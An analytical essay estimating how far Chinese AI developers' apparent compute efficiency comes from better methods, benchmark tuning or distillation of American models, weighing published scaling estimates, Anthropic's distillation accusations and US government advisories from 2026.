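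Developers can also finish a model some time before they release it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. If American developers hold their models back longer than Chinese developers do, for instance to test their safety, the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates. The newsletter's rough guess is that this could add about a month.

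All of these figures describe the past, so they don't show how long a Chinese developer will need to reach today's frontier. For the level of Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimated 6.6 to 12.5 months.

### Scores inflated by tuning

A developer can raise its benchmark scores without making its model much better at anything else. Public test questions may end up in the training text, so the model has in effect seen the answers. Developers can also train on large numbers of similar problems, or choose the version of a model that does best on the tests. A company that reports its own results can leave out the unfavourable ones. All of this makes a model look better than it is and so creates an apparent mismatch between its performance and its compute.

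Held-out tests, whose questions the organisers keep secret, make tuning much harder. To measure the effect of tuning, Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular public benchmark for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Because inflation differed between developers, an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

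Kimi K3's early results fit this pattern, but they don't prove that Moonshot tuned the model to the tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to scaling01, two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills or work with very long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. But K3 may have done worse there because it is weaker at mathematics than at programming, not because most of the problems are private.

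Epoch AI limits score inflation by running many tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but it acknowledges that developers can still tune to its benchmarks. It reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would mean its index understates their distance from the frontier. High scores can exaggerate the usefulness of American models too. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index. Inflation distorts a comparison between two developers, though, only if one's scores are more inflated than the other's.

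### The raw shortfall

The raw shortfall is the number of times more compute a frontier developer used to reach a given performance than the suspected developer did. It is the starting point for the unexplained factor, before the analyst has subtracted any known causes. The calculation is

$$\text{raw shortfall} = R \times g^{-L/12}$$

Here R is today's frontier training compute divided by the rival's, g is the factor by which frontier compute grows each year, and L is the rival's lag in months.

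If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the frontier model of seven months ago used 5^(-7/12), or 0.39, of today's frontier compute. If a rival matches that model with a tenth of today's frontier compute, the older model used 3.9 times as much compute as the rival. The earlier figure of 4.5 for the same developer assumed fourfold growth.

All three inputs are assumptions. The next table keeps the tenfold difference in compute and varies the other two:

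| Lag | Threefold growth | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 4 months | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 7 months | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 8 months | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 14 months | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The growth rate of compute in the largest training runs is hard to check because leading American developers don't publish the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold. None of these rates can substitute for that of the largest training runs, which can grow faster than spending if chips become cheaper for the same performance or if a developer devotes more of its compute to a single run.

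The lag is the more important of the two inputs in the table. At fivefold growth, the shortfall would be 8.2 with a lag like the one scaling01 measured for Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and 3.4 with CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tuning can also make the lag look shorter than it is. If three points of the rival's score on the Epoch index came from tuning that the frontier developer didn't do, the rival's true lag would be about two and a half months longer, and the shortfall would fall from 3.9 to 2.8.

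The estimate of a tenfold difference in compute could be further off than either. With the margin of about 4.7 given earlier for the ratio of two good estimates, the raw shortfall could be anywhere from 0.8 to 18. At 0.8, the rival would have used more compute than the frontier developer did for the same performance. National figures avoid some of this uncertainty, but they compare countries, not labs. Bogaart and colleagues reported that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, a ratio of about seven. With the same lag and growth, the shortfall for China as a whole would be 2.8. These figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

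The calculation also treats the older frontier model as a fair standard for how much performance a given amount of compute should produce. Judging by GPT-5 and Grok 4, leading American developers can differ by a factor of 7.6, nearly twice the 3.9 in the example. The rival trained its model seven months later than the frontier developer, and any improvement in methods during that time would reduce the shortfall further.

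## Better methods as an innocent explanation

A developer that reaches a given level of performance seven months after the frontier has had seven more months to find or learn better methods. Better methods could explain some or all of the hypothetical rival's 3.9-fold shortfall, depending on how fast methods improve. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and the highest may partly reflect the copying that an analyst is trying to detect.

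### How analysts measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same performance. If developers needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score last year and need 2 × 10^24 today, methods have become five times as efficient. Better training data counts too, because it also saves compute.

Estimates of how much compute better methods save depend on the target score the analyst picks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes this point about image recognition, where researchers had found a 44-fold saving in the compute needed to match a well-known older model. Early models could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to save little. Those models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes the saving look enormous.

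*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) is the usually cited source for language models. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. The estimate comes from about 180 models from 2012 to 2023, fitted to a version of the Chinchilla formula. That formula predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, and the paper's version lets each parameter and token count for more every year. The 90% interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between 64 and 1.5.

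That estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, not on the developer. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI article by one of the paper's co-authors, calls this assumption clearly false. The assumption is awkward for an analyst who suspects theft, because the analyst is trying to explain differences between developers.

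Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, used benchmark scores instead of loss. Their formula is

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where F is training compute, k is how much a model gains from additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

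This result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. With the Llama 2 family alone, the estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year. With the Llama 3.1 family alone, the factor is 20. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to between 1 and 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis index. At each level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and used the slope to estimate the yearly reduction. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by about 60× in a weighted average across levels. Individual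 levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000×, so neither summary figure is precise.

| Estimate | What it measures | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models, without known distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | One author's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | |
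| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 | |
| Scher, overall judgment | Catching up, all evidence | 20 | 2–200 |

### Why followers gain faster than leaders

Some of the disagreement arises because Scher was measuring something different. A leader's methods improve when it can reach a new level of performance with less compute than its old methods would have needed. Catching up means reaching a level that somebody has already reached, and Scher gives several reasons why this should be quicker. The existing model can be used to generate training data for later ones. Its release shows that the performance is possible, which encourages others to try, and the methods behind it may spread.

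The first developer to reach a level may also have used far more compute than it needed. The 30,000-fold rate comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, and a tenfold improvement in methods within that week is implausible. Even without Grok 3, the line for that level remains very steep.

One commenter on Scher's post objected that catching up with Grok or Llama differs from catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models use compute more efficiently. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that 3 was too low for catching up but still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests.

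Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer. This shifts some of the compute from training to use, so measuring training compute alone overstates the savings. Scher found that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. It was released seven and a half months later. But the newer model cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer.

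### What Chinese developers have published

A yearly rate doesn't show whether a particular developer had methods good enough to explain its results. DeepSeek and Moonshot have described many of their methods, so outsiders can examine the savings from each one.

**Sparse mixture of experts.** In DeepSeek-V3, a small router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the best eight. One further expert processes every token. The model can therefore spread what it learns over far more parameters than it uses for any one token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that this design reduces compute by a factor of about 2 compared with a dense model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026 by an author who claims no expertise in training such models,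 suggests a factor of 3 for DeepSeek's refined version.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K2, which has 384 experts and also uses eight per token, a ratio of 48 to 1. In Moonshot's experiments, a ratio of 8 to 1 needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss, while DeepSeek's ratio of 32 to 1 needed only 1.15 times as much.

Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. The model keeps a record of every earlier token so that attention can refer back to it. With standard attention, a model of DeepSeek-V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's version stores a compressed record of 576 numbers, a 57-fold reduction, and reconstructs the rest when needed. Long texts therefore take much less memory, and a chip can serve more users at once. The method hardly changes the number of operations in pre-training, but it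 helps in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts.

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in a faster 8-bit format. The format covers a narrow range of numbers and rounds coarsely, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. Training in 8-bit shortens the run but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can explain why a developer needed few chips, but not why a model performs well for the number of operations used to train it.

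Muon is an optimizer, the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter based on its own recent history. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a single grid and evens out the change across it, so that a few strong patterns don't outweigh the weaker ones. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW. Large runs with Muon tended to become unstable, so Moonshot added a step for its K2 model that scales down some attention parameters whenever attention scores grow too large.

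This kind of saving may be overstated if the method it is measured against was poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers long considered SGD, an older optimizer, much worse than Adam, on which AdamW is based. Others later showed that careful tuning nearly closed the gap. A better-tuned AdamW might similarly reduce Muon's advantage.

Multiplying the savings from mixture of experts and Muon gives a factor of 4 to 6, more than the rival's whole shortfall of 3.9. But a technique explains the shortfall only if the older frontier model didn't use it. American developers use mixtures of experts too, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b, and the leading ones don't publish the design of their best models, so the older model may already have used the same techniques.

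Most of these ideas were never secret. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models leading up to them. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, and that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. Similarly, Muon came from an American researcher, Keller Jordan, who published it in 2024.

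Developing such techniques doesn't necessarily take many chips either. A laboratory with eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow a rival country's progress in methods. However, the calculation counts only the experiments in the original papers. It leaves out failed attempts and often the more compute-intensive work of checking that a technique still helps in a large model. A developer with little compute can easily come up with a good idea but may struggle to find out which of its ideas are worth using.

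### How much of the progress comes from new algorithms

The four techniques can't explain a 6- or 16-fold saving in compute every year, and researchers disagree about what does. In ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Multiplying the individual savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the benefits of different techniques can partly overlap.

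Even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total saving in compute was less than 100-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold over about the same period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale.

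If most of the measured progress comes from old ideas that became more valuable as developers built larger models, the innocent explanation is weaker. The rival and the frontier developer both adopted the Transformer and the Chinchilla findings years ago, so neither change can account for a gap that opened in the past seven months. The forum post reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that improvements to the core algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. At that rate, seven months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2, leaving a factor of 3.4 of the rival's 3.9-fold gap unexplained.

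However, the experiments are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of the number DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stops in 2023, before DeepSeek and Moonshot published most of their work, and does not test data or reinforcement learning.

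Better data may be the larger part of the explanation. According to Epoch AI, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Models also improved considerably in a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale.

Several improvements can combine to produce a large saving. A small project called nanochat matched OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. The forum post's author guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better algorithms (5), software that uses the chips better (2.5), and better data (8). Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, by those guesses 40-fold in total, or about 1.7-fold per year.

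The same post warns against counting an improvement twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back up to 60%. They have done valuable work, but an analyst who assumes 60% when calculating the run's compute has already included the benefit.

### What remains of the shortfall

The rival's shortfall after allowing for better methods is

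$$\text{remaining shortfall} = \frac{3.9}{r^{7/12}}$$

where r is the yearly saving from better methods.

| Yearly saving | Saving over seven months | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 10.9 | 0.4 |

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about 10-fold progress a year, which would explain the whole shortfall. The uncertainty within a single estimate matters as much as the choice between estimates. The 6-fold estimate has a range of 1 to 50. A value of 1 means no progress and would leave the full 3.9-fold shortfall unexplained. A value of 50 would leave 0.4, and a result below 1 means that the rival did worse than the trend would predict.

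The individual techniques should not come off again after this calculation, since the yearly rate already includes advances like them.

Better methods explain less when the rival is closer to the frontier. At one of the lags measured for Kimi K3, only a month and a half, the raw shortfall was a factor of 8.2. Threefold yearly progress reduces it to 7.1, and even sixteenfold progress leaves 5.8. A developer that nearly matches the frontier with a tenth of the compute has had little time to benefit from general progress, so either it has unusually good methods of its own or there is some other explanation. Moonshot does claim an efficiency gain for K3.

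### Whether the rates themselves are innocent

An analyst who subtracts a catch-up rate assumes that other followers caught up by honest means. Scher's data includes models whose developers may have trained them on a rival's outputs, and could in principle include some that benefited from stolen methods. If copying were common, it would raise the rate, and a developer that copied would look normal beside the others. The 0.8 in the table would mean only that the rival had caught up no faster than usual.

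Scher deliberately kept distilled models in the data. That makes sense in a study of how quickly AI capabilities spread, since developers will use existing models to train new ones. But the choice is unsuitable for a theft investigation, which has to distinguish a developer's own discoveries from what it took.

Ho, Denain and colleagues got 6 times a year when they removed the models they knew to be distilled, and 5 when they included them. Distillation could matter more than the gap between these figures suggests because, as the authors acknowledge, public information often doesn't reveal whether a model is distilled. They suspect, for instance, that OpenAI partly distilled its o3 model from its own GPT-4.5. Putting the distilled models back also added a fourth model family to the calculation of k, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of distillation.

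That effect can be large. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A few unrecognised cases like this could make a trend line much steeper.

Distillation can also be legitimate. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B partly on the outputs of its own larger models, so some of the tenfold reduction in training compute from Qwen2.5-72B came from distillation. But the two models scored about the same before post-training, which suggests that much of the reduction had other causes. An analyst who saw only the training compute and the scores could not tell whether the teacher model belonged to Alibaba or to a competitor.

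A leading developer's progress over its own earlier models is less open to this objection, because the developer had little to gain from copying others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge. From cases like this, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over seven months, that would reduce the compute the rival needs by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, leaving a shortfall of 2.6-fold at the slower rate and 1.5-fold at the faster one. The 3-fold rate for 2012 to 2023 is within Epoch AI's range and comes from a period when leading developers still published many of their methods, so there was less to steal.

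This approach is probably too strict for a follower, which can lawfully read published papers, hire experienced researchers and avoid ideas that others have shown to fail. An honest follower's rate should therefore be between the leader's rate and the measured catch-up rate, but none of these studies shows where.

An analyst who uses the catch-up rate anyway should not make a separate deduction for distillation. Dividing 3.9 by 5.0 for catching up and then by 3 for distillation would give 0.26. The rival would appear to have had almost four times as much compute as it needed, largely because the analyst had counted the same saving twice.

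## Training on a rival's outputs as a cheap source of capability

Distillation saves compute because another developer has already used the compute needed to find the good answers. A developer without a teacher model usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's attempts at hard problems, and uses compute on the failed attempts too. According to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), an unsigned survey of the research, DeepSeek generated 512 answers at each of thousands of training steps for its reasoning model R1.

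Distillation trains a student model on answers that already work, and the student can learn more from each answer than it would from an attempt in reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning gives a model one reward per attempt, while distillation can correct it at every token. A 5,000-token answer therefore provides up to 5,000 corrections instead of a single reward, though many teach the student little because it could already predict the next token.

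In the original form of distillation, the student model is trained on the probabilities the teacher model assigns to alternative answers as well as on its chosen answer. A teacher that labels a picture "cat" might give "leopard" 15% and "horse" 5%, so the student learns that cats look more like leopards than horses. Customers of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude normally get only the text. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for training on such text, but American officials and developers call both methods distillation.

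### What the experiments measured

In its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a larger model gives to each token. Alibaba tried both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on answers written by larger Qwen models (off-policy distillation). It then tested the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems.

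| Training | Score on AIME 2024 | Additional GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation (starting point) | 55.0% | |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the compute. The 19-point difference between 74.4% and 55.0% is the benefit of adding on-policy distillation as a second stage, because the model that scored 74.4% had been through both stages. The survey instead presents the difference as the advantage of on-policy over off-policy distillation.

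A developer could not expect the same saving from a rival's closed model, because Alibaba used its own Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B as teachers and had access to their token probabilities. However, the survey cites a 2025 method from Microsoft Research that does on-policy distillation with the teacher's text alone, which would let outsiders use the approach. Alibaba also saved only 16,120 GPU hours, about 0.6% of what DeepSeek reported for V3, although the saving would be much larger for a large student.

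DeepSeek ran a similar comparison with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to the survey, the version trained on R1's outputs scored 25 points higher than the version trained with reinforcement learning from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples contained about 4 billion tokens. By the 6NT formula, training the model on them once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took more than 4,000 times as much.

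Epoch AI believes the student model had access to R1's token probabilities, while the survey describes training on R1's written reasoning. If the survey is right, a developer with only a rival's text might get similar gains, as long as the text included the reasoning. DeepSeek used 800,000 selected written examples, which fits the survey's account better.

Epoch AI also compared distillation with additional pre-training. Matching the distilled models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, would have taken several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it would have taken hundreds of times as much or more. The saving varies so much between tests that it is a poor guide to general ability.

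The evidence for broad compute savings is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" is based on examples like these.

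### What does not transfer

Student models that see only a teacher model's final answers mostly learn its style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that increasing a 13-billion-parameter model's imitation data from 25 million to 150 million tokens hardly changed its scores on general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. But 150 million tokens is less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek used to distil R1, so the experiment doesn't show what a large collection of worked reasoning can do.

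Student models have trouble with unfamiliar problems even when their training data includes the reasoning. In another study that the survey cites, researchers at Google and Berkeley trained models on the same tasks, either by reinforcement learning or on written examples, and then changed the tasks. The models trained by reinforcement learning improved by 3.5 to 11% on the changed tasks, while those trained on written examples got worse by as much as 79.5%. The distilled R1 models also lost 6 to 14% of their accuracy on slightly rephrased problems.

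Small students retain much less than large ones. Epoch AI lists these scores for R1 and the Qwen models that learned from it:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

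The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA. A distilled model can therefore seem closer to its teacher on some tests than it is overall.

### Anthropic's figures and what they amount to

Anthropic, which sells Claude, made the most detailed accusation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It said all three mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, tool use or programming abilities.

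Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. Epoch AI uses Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens each, which gives the totals below. The last column compares these totals with the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

| Developer | Exchanges (at least) | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Share of V3's pre-training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.01% |
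| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 0.2% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 0.9% |
| All three | 16.55 million | 166 billion | 1.1% |

This is very little text by the standards of pre-training. But DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax's total is more than 30 times that. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's total is less than half the amount it used to distil R1.

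The figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange is a rough guess, and the useful amount could be much lower. When a model works through a long task with tools, each new request usually repeats the conversation so far, so many of the tokens would be duplicates. Developers also throw out bad answers.

The text would have been cheap for MiniMax. Its 130 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million at the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI once charged for GPT-4o. That is less than 1% of MiniMax's $141 million yearly bill for research and development compute. Even if Claude cost five times as much, the tokens would cost less than 5% of that bill.

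Anthropic says that DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, rather than to collect answers to copy. Such grading would be valuable for tasks without a single correct answer, but the number of exchanges limits how much Claude could have done. At 512 answers per step, 150,000 gradings would cover only about 290 steps. DeepSeek could grade more answers by training its own grading model on Claude's verdicts.

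Anthropic has good evidence about who sent the requests, which it attributed with "high confidence" based on internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

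Anthropic could see the requests but not the training, so it is much less certain what the three developers did with the answers. Anthropic nevertheless claims that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It competes with these developers and has consistently supported export controls on chips. The same post cites the campaigns to argue for those controls, so the claim about progress warrants more skepticism than the account of the requests.

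### Other accusations and the Chinese replies

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China the same month, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The passages quoted there don't include the number of requests. Microsoft's security researchers had reported as early as 2024 that people they believed to be connected to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

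The US government then made the same accusation and linked it to cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a memo of 23 April 2026 in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The embassy had also said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, which covered a State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

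On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies alleged that the six companies had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Reuters, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, 2026).

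An intelligence agency can have unpublished evidence, so the advisory may deserve more weight than its public details justify. Those details don't show that distillation was the core of anyone's strategy. Billions of tokens are enough to help with post-training, but the six companies also pre-trained models on trillions. The reported list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 also includes xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, or CyberScoop may have condensed the list.

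On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report, which found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The chairmen credit federal investigations for the evidence of harvesting and list the September advisory among their sources, so the report is at best a partly independent confirmation. The three companies they name as having supplied documents, Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, use Chinese models and could say little about how they were trained. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the committees also accused American data-labelling companies of supplying Chinese developers with training data, which would be a separate source of progress.

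Reuters found evidence from the Chinese side in a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times published the review in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters also found specialists preparing the data and Chinese companies building software to automate such work.

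These documents are convincing because the people who did the work wrote many of them and had no reason to incriminate themselves. They show that distilling American models is common and fairly open in China, but not how much of it went into the leading models. A project with 10,750 examples is tiny compared with the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. The government documents encourage distillation in general, mostly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct anyone to distil American models.

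When US officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments. Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters.

### How much of the gap distillation explains

American officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation matters, and each side has an obvious interest in its answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

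Some independent commentators are also sceptical. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from frontier models is a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but calls it "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to those models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Even Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model.

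The dates of the campaigns and model releases give some indication of which models could have benefited. According to the survey, DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude began around July 2025, months after it released V3 and R1, so that use can't explain the performance of the two models that first caused alarm. Those models could still have benefited from the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek allegedly collected in 2024. The connection is closest for MiniMax, because Anthropic observed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February 2026, a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That left very little time to collect answers and train on them, so most of any benefit to M2.5 must have come from older versions of Claude.

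The compute figures also limit what cheaper post-training can explain. Suppose that distillation makes post-training ten times cheaper, as in Alibaba's experiment, and leaves pre-training unchanged. The total training compute then falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9p}$$

where p is the share of training compute that post-training would normally take.

| Normal share of post-training | Reduction in total training compute |
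|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 3.1 |

Post-training would have to take about three quarters of all training compute to reach the illustrative factor of three used earlier. Its share for MiniMax-M1 was under 14%, based on the figures given earlier for reinforcement learning and additional pre-training. Post-training's share has probably grown since then, but leading American developers do not publish theirs.

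Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it is based on how much extra pre-training would have produced the same scores. That is a poor comparison for a frontier reasoning model, because its developer would have used reinforcement learning to reach those scores. Distillation can still save pre-training compute by letting a smaller model perform nearly as well as a larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 needs well under half as many operations per token as R1 and scored 59.1% on GPQA, compared with R1's 71.5%. A several-fold saving is therefore possible, with some loss of ability.

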